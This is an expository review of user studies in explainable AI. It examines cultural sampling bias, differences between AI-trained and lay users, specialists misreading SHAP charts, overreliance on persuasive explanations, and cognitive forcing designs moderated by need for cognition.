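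Peters and Carman checked how broadly researchers generalized in the 107 papers that gave a country or region. They applied their earlier rule, under which a paper counts as "unrestricted" if it makes even one broad claim.

| Sample | Restricted conclusions | Unrestricted conclusions | Share unrestricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only WEIRD | 24 | 63 | 72% |
| Mixed | 4 | 7 | 64% |
| Only non-WEIRD | 4 | 5 | 56% |
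| All | 32 | 75 | 70% |

Papers with mixed samples were not the most likely to make broad claims, as they would have been if researchers matched their claims to their samples. But the table includes too few papers to say much about this. Only 11 had mixed samples, so the 95% interval around their 64% runs from about 35% to 85%, and chance could easily produce the differences between the three groups (p = .51).

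Peters and Carman also emphasize that 68 of the 75 papers with unrestricted conclusions (90.7%) had samples that were entirely WEIRD or entirely non-WEIRD. The share was almost the same among all 107 papers (96, or 89.7%), so researchers who generalized broadly were no worse than the rest at recruiting varied samples. Most of the papers drew unrestricted conclusions even though few had varied samples.

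A mixed sample is not much of a safeguard. A study of 190 Americans and 10 Indians would count as mixed, but its average would almost entirely reflect the Americans' responses.

Stakeholders who read only literature reviews would seldom have learned any of this. In September 2022 Peters and Carman found 34 reviews of user studies in explainable AI. In 28 of them the reviewers did not mention that people's responses to explanations might vary with culture, and in 32 they did not comment on WEIRD sampling. Only one review included a warning about overgeneralization, that the greatest challenge was "simply resisting the urge to overgeneralize experimental results". Peters and Carman found overgeneralizations in that review too. In 28 of the 34, the reviewers drew conclusions about users or people in general.

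Peters and Carman accept that a broad claim from a WEIRD sample can be justified if the researchers had good reason to think that culture made no difference to what they were studying. They argue that the paper should then give that reason, but in more than 90% of papers there was no sign that anyone had considered whether culture mattered.

This may seem to ask too much, since no paper can list every trait its researchers assumed to be irrelevant. Nobody expects them to explain, for example, why left-handed people would respond in the same way. Culture is different only if there is already reason to suspect that it matters. The charge of overgeneralization therefore depends heavily on the psychological studies, and on whether their results carry over from people to machines.

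### Do people explain machines as they explain people?

The studies of internal and external explanations are about how people explain the behaviour of living things, usually other people. Peters and Carman say they know of no study that tested whether the same cultural differences appear when people read explanations of an AI model's output.

One of the best-known studies gives some reason to doubt that explanations tested on Western participants suit people elsewhere. For *Culture and Cause* (1994), Morris and Peng showed cartoon animations to American and Chinese students. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe these animations in detail in *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*. In some, a blue fish joined a group of fish or swam away from it. The Chinese students tended to explain the fish's movements by external factors and the Americans by internal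 ones. Other animations showed a circle and a rectangle, and the two nationalities did not differ in how they explained these. Morris and Peng concluded that the cultural difference applies to social events but not physical ones.

Peters and Carman's argument depends on whether people treat a credit model more like the fish or the rectangle. A chatbot that tells users what it "thinks" probably seems more like the fish, and a column of feature scores more like the rectangle. If so, cultural differences should be largest where explanations use words for mental states, and developers could avoid much of the problem by writing explanations impersonally. This is a guess, but researchers could easily test it, for example with the ShapeBot sentences.

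Cultures may also differ in how far people see machines as social beings. Peters and Carman cite a study in which participants from non-WEIRD countries emphasized that virtual agents are artificial, while those from WEIRD countries emphasized how human the agents seem. They present this as another difference designers should know about, but it is also a problem for their main argument, because the people they expect to want external explanations may be the least inclined to explain a machine as they would explain a person.

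Other differences on their list do not depend on this analogy. In one study, Malaysian participants preferred more detailed explanations of unclear situations, while Americans preferred simpler ones. In another, Chinese users scanned the whole web page, while Australians concentrated on the text. These differences could easily change how someone reads a screen of feature scores, even if they think of the model as a calculator. A developer who wants to know what might go wrong abroad may do better to start with them than with the contrast between internal and external explanations.

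The purpose of a culturally suitable explanation also matters. Peters and Carman warn in *Understanding AI outputs*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, that people who get no satisfactory explanation will probably distrust an AI system even if its decisions are accurate. They would then trust the system less than it deserves, which would be a failure of calibration.

But an explanation in a familiar style may please people without helping them notice when the model is wrong. A refused loan applicant might be content to hear that banks are lending less this year, and never find out that the model had misread her income. A study that measured only satisfaction would count this explanation as a success.

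### Country as a stand-in for culture

Peters and Carman sorted participants into individualist and collectivist cultures by country because most papers gave no other clue to their culture. They warn that both groups are varied and not always clearly distinct, and that treating them as uniform risks stereotyping users. Linxen and colleagues point out that people within one country can be very diverse, and that many people in Western countries are neither rich nor highly educated.

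The harm the labels do depends on how well they predict what an individual needs. Suppose that 60% of people in one country prefer external explanations and 40% do in another of the same size. A company that gives everyone the same kind of explanation will suit half of its users. If it gives external explanations in the first country and internal ones in the second, it will suit 60%. Letting people choose would work better than guessing from their country. If the split were as sharp as the one between Los Angeles and Seoul, country would be a very good guide, but those participants were judging human wrongdoers, so the same split may not hold for explanations of AI.

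Wang and colleagues' results suggest that the same person can favor internal or external explanations, depending on cultural cues. They showed students in mainland China pictures associated with Chinese or American culture, then asked them to explain events. The students gave more external explanations after the Chinese pictures and more internal ones after the American pictures. Chinese adults born before 1978, when the country began to open up to foreign business, did not show this shift.

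This result needs caution because the researchers did not register their plans in advance and had only about 36 students in each group when they ran the experiment in Hong Kong. If the effect is real, however, a label like "Chinese user" obscures differences between generations as well as between individuals. A young person in Shanghai might even read the same explanation differently in an app that looked American.

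Peters and Carman suggest that researchers measure culture in several ways instead of settling on one definition. Researchers would record each participant's nationality, ethnic background, country of residence, home language, and answers to some established questions about individualism and collectivism. They could then see which of these best predicts how people respond to explanations, and use the data to reweight a result for a new population.

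Peters and Carman recommend the recruitment sites Prolific and LabintheWild for getting more varied samples than Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where about 80% of workers are American. Researchers had used Mechanical Turk in 60 of the 206 studies and Prolific in 19. Changing sites would still leave out people who don't do online studies, who may find explanations hardest to follow. Peters and Carman note that reaching people without computers may require conventional recruitment.

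### Experiments in more than one country

Researchers have published several relevant experiments since Peters and Carman's review, though some are about what people want from AI rather than what explanations do. In *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025) ran a discrete choice experiment with 829 people in the United States, China, Germany and Australia. In this kind of experiment, participants choose between options with different features, and researchers infer from the choices how much each feature matters. The features here were 11 ethical principles for AI systems. Privacy, fairness and transparency mattered most overall, but preferences differed between countries and between medical, financial and educational uses. The largest group, 47% of participants, had no particular preference for any principle except responsibility.

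This is useful to a company deciding what to promise its customers, but it is only weak evidence about explanations. In the list of principles that Carroll and colleagues used, "transparency" covers disclosure and communication as well as explainability. People can also value transparency and still misread a feature score. To learn whether an explanation works in a country, researchers have to give it to some people there, withhold it from others and compare the results.

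*Factors influencing trust in algorithmic decision-making* (Marmolejo-Ramos, Marrone and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,921 people from 20 countries, including Nigeria, Cameroon, Indonesia, Vietnam and Brazil. Participants read 12 short scenarios in which an algorithm did something minor, such as suggesting restaurants, or something serious, such as choosing job candidates or deciding which patients to treat first. They then rated how likely they were to trust the algorithm regularly and to recommend it. Half the participants saw an extra sentence of explanation in the minor scenarios, and the other half saw it in the serious ones.

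The explanations had no significant effect on trust overall (p = .34). They affected trust only among people who did well on a statistics test, and only in the minor scenarios. The published estimates imply that the extra sentence raised trust in those scenarios by about a quarter of a point, on a scale from 0 to 5, for someone who got every statistics question right.

This null result concerns a very minimal kind of explanation. One of the sentences told participants that the algorithm "relies on clustering learning methods" and had been highly accurate, but gave no reason for any particular recommendation. Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues acknowledge that many participants may not have understood the jargon. The result is a good reason not to expect much from a technical sentence in a product description, but it has little bearing on LIME, counterfactuals or principal reasons.

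The study by Marmolejo-Ramos and colleagues also leaves the question about culture open, even though it covered 20 countries. They accounted for lower general trust in algorithms in some countries, such as Japan, but did not test whether the effect of the explanations differed between countries. A positive effect in India and a negative one in Italy could have cancelled out in the overall average, as in the loan example.

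The data are public, so someone could still run that test, but the results would be informative for only a few countries. More than 300 of the participants were in the United States, while 24 were in Colombia and 13 in Turkey. The researchers recruited through social media, and the average age was 26, so even the larger national samples are weak evidence about older people.

*The Influence of Content and Explainability on the Perception*, a chatbot study by Said, Kang and Potinteu, came closer to a direct test. They recruited 297 people in Germany and South Korea, using quotas to make the samples more representative, and varied how much contextual information a chatbot based on GPT-4 provided. Korean participants trusted the chatbot more than Germans did. Overall, participants trusted it less on contested topics such as migration than on health or entertainment. The effect of the explanation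 depended partly on where people lived and what they were reading about.

Peters and Carman's argument predicts this kind of result, but the evidence is preliminary. The conference abstract does not report the size or direction of the interactions, so Koreans may have benefited from context either more or less than Germans. The study had about 150 people in each country, divided further by explanation, so only a large interaction would be detectable. It also covered several topics and outcomes, which gave many chances to find an interaction. A chatbot company could reasonably decide to test explanations separately in Seoul and Berlin because of this result, but designing different explanations for the two cities would be premature.

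Such comparisons need larger samples than most researchers expect. *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (2025) is about making AI seem more human, not about explanations, but it illustrates the problem. The researchers recruited 400 people in each of six countries (the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil) and found that the effects on trust differed between countries. Across all 2,400 participants, they had an 80% chance of detecting a small difference (0.16 standard deviations) between two designs. Within one country, with about 100 people per design, the difference had to be 0.40 standard deviations for the same chance of detection.

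Comparing two countries is harder still, because the estimate for each country has its own chance error. With 100 people per design in each country, the effects would have to differ by about 0.57 standard deviations for a study to have the same 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference of 0.2 would take nearly 800 people per design in each country, or more than 3,000 in all. A small cross-country study that finds no difference is therefore very weak evidence that explanations work equally well everywhere.

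A bank in India that wants to know whether an explanation helps its customers can run an experiment on them alone, which takes far fewer people than a comparison between countries. If the explanation helps them, the bank does not need to know whether it would help Americans more. Without such a test, an American result justifies trying the method on Indian customers but gives little reason to expect that they will understand it.

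A larger planned experiment, registered as *AI, Complexity, and Explanations*, would sample 9,000 people, 3,000 each in the United States, Spain and Germany. Participants face a simple or a complex choice, and then a human, an AI or an AI that explains itself intervenes in their decision. The researchers record whether participants overrule the intervention, which gives them a measure of behaviour that most cross-country studies lack. The sample is large enough to reveal fairly small differences between countries, but all three countries are Western.

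WUN (2026), an international network of universities, has described a wider experiment planned across Asia, Europe, Oceania and North America. The researchers intend to build a version of ChatGPT that shows users how confident it is and why it gave an answer. They will test whether this leads ordinary users in different cultures to calibrated trust, so an explanation that persuades people to believe a wrong answer can count as a failure.

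## How people with and without AI training read the same explanations

Two people in the same country may also read an explanation differently if only one has studied AI. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues compared such people in *The Who in XAI* (2024) because they were concerned about a gap between the creators and consumers of AI. Developers tend to design explanations as if users were like themselves, and most explanation tools in use serve engineers.

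### Three robots that made the same moves

Ehsan and colleagues recruited 96 undergraduates on an AI course at a large US public university and, by their count, 83 American crowd workers from Mechanical Turk. The workers had to say they knew nothing about AI or programming. Everyone also took a five-question test, on which the students averaged 4.73 and the workers 0.91. This was more careful than usual, since according to Ziadeh and Knoche most researchers only ask participants to rate their own knowledge.

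Participants imagined they were space explorers stranded under a dome, with their food beyond a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. They watched videos of three robots trying to fetch it, sometimes successfully. The robots ran the same program and made identical moves, differing only in their running commentary.

One robot gave reasons in words, for example that it had to wait for a gap between the boulders. Another only stated its action, as in "I will stand still." The third displayed five numbers, which were Q-values.

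A Q-value is the program's estimate of how much reward it can expect in total if it takes a certain action now and the best available actions afterwards. The program learns these estimates by trial and error, adjusting them after every practice move:

new Q = old Q + learning rate × (reward + discount × best Q in the next situation − old Q)

The learning rate sets how far one experience can shift the estimate, and the discount makes later rewards count for less. After training, the program picks the action with the highest Q-value. On one screen, the numbers included 1.33, −9.98 and 2.07. The robot stood still because that action had the highest value, 2.07. Participants did not know that these were Q-values or which number went with which action.

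Even with labels, Q-values would not have explained why one action was better than another. If a boulder ends a practice run, the program lowers its estimate but keeps no record of the boulder.

*Human-centered Explainable AI* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2020) describes an earlier version of the method that produced the robot's reasons, built for the arcade game Frogger. The researchers collected more than 2,000 spoken explanations from 60 people as they played, and trained a neural network to "translate" game situations and moves into similar explanations. The network produces what a person might plausibly have said, and Ehsan and Riedl accept that this gives up an accurate view of how the program decides. So of the three commentaries, only the numbers came directly from the robot's decision process.

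### How the students and the workers ranked the robots

Participants ranked the robots from first to third on five dimensions and explained each ranking in writing. In this table, "level" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Dimension | AI students | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the robot | Reasons first; announcements and numbers level | Reasons and announcements level; numbers last |
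| Friendliness | Reasons, announcements, numbers | Reasons, announcements, numbers |
| Intelligence | Reasons, numbers, announcements | No detectable preference |
| Willingness to give a second chance | Reasons first; announcements and numbers level | Reasons and announcements level; numbers last |
| Understandability | Reasons, announcements, numbers | Reasons and announcements level; numbers last |

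The robots made identical moves, so none deserved more confidence than the others. Participants who had more confidence in one were responding to its commentary, so their extra confidence was unwarranted under the definition of warranted trust given earlier. But Ehsan and colleagues did not allow ties, so even participants who saw no difference had to rank one robot first.

On confidence, the students ranked reasons significantly above announcements (p < .001) and the workers did not (p = .362), but this pattern can arise even when the groups differ very little. The paper's appendix has a direct test of whether the students favoured reasons over announcements more strongly than the workers did. The evidence that they did is weak for confidence alone (p = .11) and much stronger for all five dimensions combined (p = .0001). However, the combined analysis appears to treat five rankings by one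 person as if they came from five people, which would make the p-value too small.

The groups differed more clearly in how they ranked announcements against numbers. On confidence, the workers preferred announcements more strongly than the students did (p = .002). Across all dimensions, the odds of a higher ranking were 6.9 times as high for announcements as for numbers among the workers, compared with 1.6 times among the students.

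The number of workers who took part is also in some doubt. With 83 workers and 96 students, the workers' standard errors should be about 8% larger than the students'. In the appendix they are around 30% larger, which would fit a group of 50 to 60 workers. The highest-numbered worker quoted is also number 53. A smaller group would not reverse any of the results, but it would make "no detectable preference" among the workers even weaker evidence that they had none.

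### Why both groups had faith in numbers

The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, but they thought the robot that displayed numbers was more intelligent. All three robots were using the same algorithm, but in their written answers, many students took the numbers as a sign that the robot was following an algorithm. One student wrote that the robot's "under-the-hood math" made it more trustworthy.

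Some of the workers were impressed for nearly the opposite reason. One considered the robot intelligent because its output was impossible to understand. Others associated numbers with precision and words with subjectivity.

Ehsan and colleagues explain this with different heuristics, or mental shortcuts, that lead both groups to conclude that the robot is clever. Students who have worked with algorithms may have learned to associate mathematics with logic, even when they cannot follow the mathematics. People without that experience may instead assume that anything so hard to read must come from a superior intelligence.

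Ehsan and colleagues also use the concept of appropriation, which means using a technology in ways its designers did not plan. They included the announcements as a neutral baseline with no explanatory value, but workers found them reassuring because they could check that the robot was doing what it said. Students saw the numbers as material for diagnosing faults, and several believed they could work out what was wrong with the robot if they had time to study the numbers. Ehsan and colleagues think the students greatly overestimated what they could do with them.

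It is harder to say how common these ways of thinking were, because the paper describes them with words like "many" and "some" rather than counts. The evidence of faith in numbers is also weaker for the workers, who ranked the numbers last on all of the five dimensions except intelligence.

The students' faith in the numbers was also partly justified. A few of them worked out that the robot chose the action with the highest number. They could have used this to predict its next move if they had known which number went with which action. An engineer with labelled Q-values could find situations in which the program had overvalued a dangerous move. Ehsan and colleagues suggest a display that gives reasons in words and shows the Q-values behind them on request. But most of the students could not yet use the numbers, so they were wrong to give the robot credit for them.

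Neither group seems to have questioned the robot's verbal reasons, although these were the least faithful to how it decided. Participants liked the humour and personality of the robot that gave them, and many felt as if they were talking to a friend. A developer who used the rankings to decide which explanation to trust would choose the one generated to sound like a person.

*Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) uses the experiment as an example of harm that nobody intended, since the researchers displayed the numbers in good faith. A dishonest company could deliberately get the same effect by displaying invented numbers.

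### What a developer would have concluded from one group

A developer who had tested only the students would probably have paid for the reasons, which are expensive because the network learns from human explanations. If the budget ran out, numbers would have seemed a reasonable substitute, since the students rated them about the same as announcements on confidence and higher on intelligence.

If the study had included only the workers, the developer might have dropped the numbers and saved money by using announcements, which are just stock phrases. The workers preferred reasons to announcements overall, but when each dimension was considered separately, the preference was significant only for friendliness.

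Testing both groups and averaging the results would not have solved the problem. Across both groups combined, the odds of a higher ranking were 2.66 times as great for announcements as for numbers. That ratio is too high for the students (1.6) and far too low for the workers (6.9), and it would change with the proportion of students in the sample, as in the loan example.

The experiment also can't show which commentary helps people notice that a robot is about to fail, because participants only ranked their impressions.

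### Was it the AI training?

Age and education are unlikely to explain much of the difference. All participants were adults no older than 25, and the groups did not differ significantly in age (p = .505) or education (p = .146). This narrow age range means the experiment provides no evidence about older people with or without AI training.

The two groups also differed in other ways. The workers had never learned to program, so the students' preferences might come from programming or mathematics rather than AI. The students might also have had these preferences before the course, since people who like numbers are more likely to sign up for one. They took part soon after exams on reinforcement learning, the technique behind the robots, so they may have felt that they should be able to read the numbers.

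Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not assign people to groups at random and that familiarity with technology could be a confounding factor. Testing students before and after the course would help, especially alongside similar students not taking it. Comparing the AI students with students of other subjects, which Ehsan and colleagues mention as a possible next step, would also help.

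A company choosing a screen for an audience like one of these groups can use the result without knowing why the groups differ. The cause matters more to a bank that plans to send its loan officers on an AI course in the hope that they will read explanations more critically. The experiment offers little support for that plan, because if AI training caused the difference, it made people more impressed by numbers they could not interpret.

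These were also third-year students rather than practitioners, and they may lose their faith in numbers after a few years of working with models that fail.

### Data scientists who could not read the charts

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied people who work with machine learning. They first interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built six such problems into an exercise with US census data and a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000 a year. Eleven people from a large technology company worked through the exercise while the researchers watched.

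Five of them used SHAP. The other six used a generalized additive model (GAM), which predicts by adding up a separate contribution from each feature, so users can see each feature's effect as a curve.

One of the problems came from a common shortcut for filling in missing data. For a tenth of the high earners, Kaur and colleagues had replaced the person's age with the average, 38, which produced a suspicious spike in the chart at that age. Only four of the 11 participants noticed the problem. One participant saw the spike and could not explain it, but decided it made sense because the explanation "clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, even though any expression of confusion or suspicion counted as finding one. They still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

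Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine learning experience. Roughly half saw the real charts. The rest saw charts that served as placebos, with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important.

People who saw the nonsense charts had less confidence in the model, but not significantly less confidence in the explanations. Only the explanations differed between conditions, so it looks as if many participants believed the charts and blamed the model. Those who saw the nonsense charts were also about as willing to put the model into use as those who saw the real ones. Overall, about two-thirds of participants rated the model as more ready than not.

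When Kaur and colleagues asked specialists what the score axis represented, at most 5.6% described it accurately for any type of chart, and around half did not understand it at all. Some participants in the smaller study had trusted the tools because they were popular and publicly available. GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users did, so the explanation method affected accuracy even among specialists.

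People who had used machine learning for longer read the charts a little more accurately and were more reluctant to put the model into use, though these analyses were exploratory. Experience was only weakly correlated with confidence in the explanations (−.17) and in the model (−.27), accounting for about 3% and 7% of the variation, although the paper describes these correlations as strong.

The study had no comparison group of lay users, so it can't show whether specialists overtrust explanations more than other people do. It does show that a software firm should not assume its engineers can read a SHAP chart. It is also more relevant to the loan example than the robot experiment is, because its charts had labels and came from tools that people use in practice.

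### Newer comparisons of technical and lay users

Studies that directly compare people with and without AI training are often very small. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes one with 36 participants of varied expertise. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reports a study of ten novices and ten experts, with each group split between two ways of presenting the explanations. With ten people per group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference between novices and experts only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations.

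In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) recorded what 283 online participants did as well as what they thought. Participants predicted whether university students would drop out, saw an AI's prediction, and then gave a final answer. Some saw no explanation, while the others saw how much each feature had influenced the AI's prediction, shown as coloured highlighting, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

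The text explanation was very persuasive to people with no AI experience. They switched to the AI's answer 76.7% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right, and 73.3% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong, so the explanation did very little to help them tell good advice from bad. Participants with AI experience switched 51.1% of the time when the AI was right and 36.9% when it was wrong.

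With bar charts, even the experienced participants followed the AI slightly more often when it was wrong (59.0%) than when it was right (53.0%). Across all formats, they followed wrong advice less often than the inexperienced participants, but they also rejected correct advice a little more often, so part of their advantage may have been general scepticism.

These figures are only suggestive. Spillner and colleagues had planned a different analysis, and switched to this one after finding that many participants had barely looked at the explanations. In the round where they hid an instruction inside an explanation, 87% of participants missed it. The AI was wrong in only four of the 15 tasks, so the results for bad advice may depend heavily on those four cases. The effect of text differed with experience by a statistically significant amount, but the size of that difference is very uncertain.

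Even so, the result is a reason for caution about the popular idea of having a language model explain the charts in words. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) tested this in *Can AI Help Explain AI?* with 128 people, who saw charts from methods including SHAP and LIME with and without an AI-written explanation. The text raised participants' perceived understanding by 0.35 points on a five-point scale and their trust by 0.26 points. The gain was largest among people who had seen the fewest explanations of this kind before.

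Truss and colleagues measured how much people felt they understood, not whether they could recognise a wrong prediction. Their result therefore doesn't show that the text helps the people who need it most, though a developer could easily read it that way. In Spillner and colleagues' study, text misled the inexperienced participants more often than the others. Before adding such text to its refusal letters, a bank would need to test it on applicants in cases where the model had made a mistake.

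## Designs that help people who enjoy effortful thinking more than others

Adding text to a refusal letter helps only the applicants who read it, and many participants in Spillner and colleagues' study barely looked at the explanations. Whether someone works through an explanation may depend partly on need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much a person seeks out and enjoys effortful thinking. The trait concerns motivation, so someone can score highly and still be bad at hard problems.

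Psychologists measure need for cognition with a questionnaire. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025) describes an established version with 18 statements, such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems". People rate how well each statement describes them, from 1 to 5. Agreeing with some statements, such as "Thinking is not my idea of fun" from a shorter questionnaire in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), indicates a low need for cognition. Researchers reverse the scores on these, so that a 1 counts as a 5, and then total or average the answers.

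Studies often split participants at the median score and call the halves "high" and "low". This is crude, since two people with nearly the same score can land in different halves. "Low" also means only lower than the other participants. If most participants are graduates, the "low" half may be fairly average for the general public.

### Making people think before they accept advice

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, suspected that people form a general impression of how competent an AI is and seldom weigh up each explanation it gives them. They also suspected that an explanation can improve that impression just by being there. If so, better explanations won't prevent much overreliance unless something also makes people think about them. Doctors already use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to interrupt snap judgments. Buçinca and colleagues call such devices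 cognitive forcing, and built three for AI advice.

Participants saw a photo of a meal and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, then choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. They made these decisions themselves, which matters because the same group had found that asking people to predict an AI's output instead can give different results.

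The researchers simulated the AI, which let them fix its accuracy at 75%. Its explanation listed the ingredients it had recognized and the four best replacements, with the carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity of each. When the AI was wrong, it had failed to recognize the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else. A participant could catch this by comparing the ingredient list with the photo and noticing, for example, that the rice was missing from the list.

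Two of the designs showed the advice and explanation immediately, and one of these also gave the AI's confidence when it was unsure. The forcing designs were:

- **On demand:** participants saw the advice and explanation only if they clicked a button.
- **Update:** participants made a decision first, then saw the advice and could change their minds.
- **Wait:** participants saw a message that the AI was processing the image for 30 seconds before the advice appeared.

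A sixth condition had no AI.

Buçinca and colleagues recruited 260 US adults on Mechanical Turk. They dropped 49 who kept choosing ingredients that were not on the plate, and 12 who had seen only extra designs that the paper does not report. More than nine in ten of the remaining 199 had attended college or were still enrolled. Each participant used two designs, with 12 scored meals per design, and the AI was wrong about three of the 12 meals in each set.

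### What forcing achieved on average

When the AI was wrong, people with ordinary explanations followed its advice about which ingredient to remove 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with forcing. Forcing also raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 27%. People with no AI found it 49% of the time, so forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the AI's wrong advice.

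Over all the meals, with right and wrong advice combined, participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. The 19-point gain on the quarter of meals with wrong advice would by itself have raised the overall score by nearly 5 points. The score rose by only 1 point, so participants with forcing must have done about 5 points worse when the advice was right.

On these rough figures, forcing reduces mistakes only if the AI is wrong more than about one time in five. A bank whose model is wrong one time in 20 could make more bad decisions with forcing, though it might accept that if wrongly following the model cost more than wrongly rejecting its advice.

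Summaries of the earlier work can easily omit this qualification. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), for example, describes that work as showing that stricter forcing improved decision quality at the cost of usability. It also describes users as having to consider why the AI might be wrong, which none of the three designs asked them to do.

It is less clear that forcing designs are less usable than Buçinca and colleagues suggest in their abstract, where they write that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. On five-point scales, average trust was 3.91 with ordinary explanations and 3.72 with forcing designs, and average willingness to use the system frequently was 3.78 and 3.62. Neither difference was statistically significant. Participants found the forcing designs more complex (2.95 against 2.64)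 but did not find the task harder.

The better evidence for a trade-off is that people who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. But this may reflect differences between people as much as between designs, because someone who readily trusts AI will accept more of its mistakes whichever design she uses.

Even mild dislike could matter to a company selling the software. One researcher suggests in Communications of the ACM that doctors and lawyers may put up with systems that demand mental effort, while consumers usually abandon them.

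### Who benefited

Buçinca and colleagues also checked whether forcing had produced an intervention-generated inequality, which occurs when an intervention helps people who already had an advantage more than it helps others, widening the gap even if everyone gains. They treated people high in need for cognition as the advantaged group because earlier studies had found that such people get more out of complex software.

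This table shows the results with ordinary explanations, followed by the results with forcing.

| Measure | Everyone | High need for cognition | Low need for cognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed it on what to remove | 64% → 48% | 77% → 57% | 50% → 37% |
| AI wrong: found the right ingredient to remove | 8% → 27% | 8% → 29% | 9% → 26% |
| AI wrong: got both ingredients right | 3% → 9% | 2% → 11% | 3% → 6% |
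| All meals: got both ingredients right | 35% → 33% | 44% → 43% | 25% → 21% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.91 → 3.72 | 3.89 → 3.56 | 3.93 → 3.93 |
| Would use it frequently (1 to 5) | 3.78 → 3.62 | 3.75 → 3.44 | 3.73 → 3.86 |

On average, forcing tripled the share of completely correct answers when the AI was wrong. The subgroups suggest that most of this gain went to people who enjoy thinking. The half of participants who enjoyed it more gained 9 points, and the other half gained 3. If only a fifth of a buyer's users resembled the first group, the expected gain would be 0.2 × 9 + 0.8 × 3 = 4.2 points, compared with 6 in the study.

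The ratings could mislead the buyer further. People high in need for cognition trusted and liked the forcing designs significantly less than ordinary explanations, while the low half did not mind them. A company that dropped forcing because of complaints would be responding mainly to the users who had gained the most from it. Their lower trust may even have been better calibrated, since the AI was wrong a quarter of the time.

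Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing might widen the gap between the two groups, and suggest stricter forcing for people low in need for cognition, who may both need it more and object to it less. They go further in their abstract, writing that cognitive motivation "moderates the effectiveness of explainable AI solutions". Peters and Carman would call that an unrestricted claim, and there is little evidence for it.

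The researchers tested each half separately and found that forcing significantly increased the share of completely correct answers only in the high half, but they did not report a test of whether the two halves' gains differed. Their published figures imply that the difference between the gains was 6 points, with a margin of error of about 8. For finding the right ingredient to remove, the gains were 21 and 17 points, and the margin of error on that 4-point difference was about 15. Chance could easily account for both differences. The percentages are also based on small counts. When the AI was wrong, the low half gave only about 15 completely correct answers in total.

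The gap in completely correct answers has another possible explanation. The two halves ended up almost equally good at noticing what the AI had missed, but they differed when they had to find the best replacement without good advice. People high in need for cognition were better at the whole task, so they may just have been better at that step. Stricter forcing would not necessarily help the others find a replacement, but some information about flavours might.

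With ordinary explanations, the half of participants who enjoyed effortful thinking less relied too much on the AI less often than the other half, but they found the right ingredient about as rarely. They more often chose something that was neither the AI's suggestion nor the right answer (38% against 16%), so their lower rate of overreliance does not mean that they were more careful.

Buçinca and colleagues planned to study this trait and included four questions about it, but they did not include a prediction about it in their hypotheses. Participants answered the questions after using their first design, which might have influenced a few of the answers. The analysis is best seen as a planned check whose result is worth testing in a larger study.

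### The opposite pattern in music recommendations

Millecamp, Htun and colleagues reported in *To Explain or not to Explain* (2019) that explanations helped people low in need for cognition more than people high in it. They asked 71 Mechanical Turk workers with Spotify accounts to make two playlists of 15 songs, one with explanations available and one without. A "Why?" button beside each recommended song opened a bar chart comparing qualities such as its tempo and danceability with what the user had asked for.

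People low in need for cognition felt more confident about the playlist they had made with explanations, while the quarter of participants who scored highest in need for cognition felt more confident about the playlist they had made without explanations. Several of these high scorers wrote that the reasons were obvious anyway.

This result is compatible with the meal experiment, because confidence in a playlist is very different from spotting an AI's mistake. It is also hard to judge how much confidence a playlist deserves. One participant high in need for cognition complained that the explanations had exposed "an arbitrary algorithmic decision". If he was right, his lower confidence was warranted.

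Millecamp and colleagues tested directly whether the effect of explanations varied with how much people enjoy effortful thinking, and found that it did (p = .003). However, they tested five traits against about ten outcomes and had not predicted this result. They say they corrected for the number of tests, but .003 is the uncorrected value for the statistic they report. Correcting for all 50 or so combinations could raise it to as much as .16.

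In a later study, from 2020, the same group did not find an effect of need for cognition on how people perceived explanations, as Cau and Spano (2025) report in *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*. The explanations in that study were always visible, and the researchers thought the trait might matter only when people have to ask for them. That would fit with the idea that forcing brings out the difference, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the results.

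### Has the subgroup effect held up?

Need for cognition can predict how well people use AI without changing how much a design helps them. If cognitive forcing raised everyone's score by ten points, people who enjoy thinking might still score higher, but the gap would be no wider. Later research gives some support to the idea that these people rely less on AI, but inconsistent support to the idea that a design helps them more.

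Cau and Spano stated their hypotheses and calculated their sample size before running the test. They asked 288 people on Prolific to accept or reject eight loan applications. Most also saw an AI's prediction, with or without an explanation. The explanations included SHAP scores and counterfactuals. The AI was wrong about three of the eight applications, and participants earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

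Cau and Spano expected people high in need for cognition to make more accurate decisions with explanations and to find the task easier. Neither prediction held. The estimated difference in accuracy was close to zero (p = .78), with a margin of error that rules out a difference larger than about 6 percentage points in either direction. In the meal experiment, the half of participants higher in need for cognition had got both ingredients right 21 percentage points more often than the lower half. People low in the trait, like the others, also ranked the explanations above the AI's prediction and confidence when asked what had mattered to their decisions.

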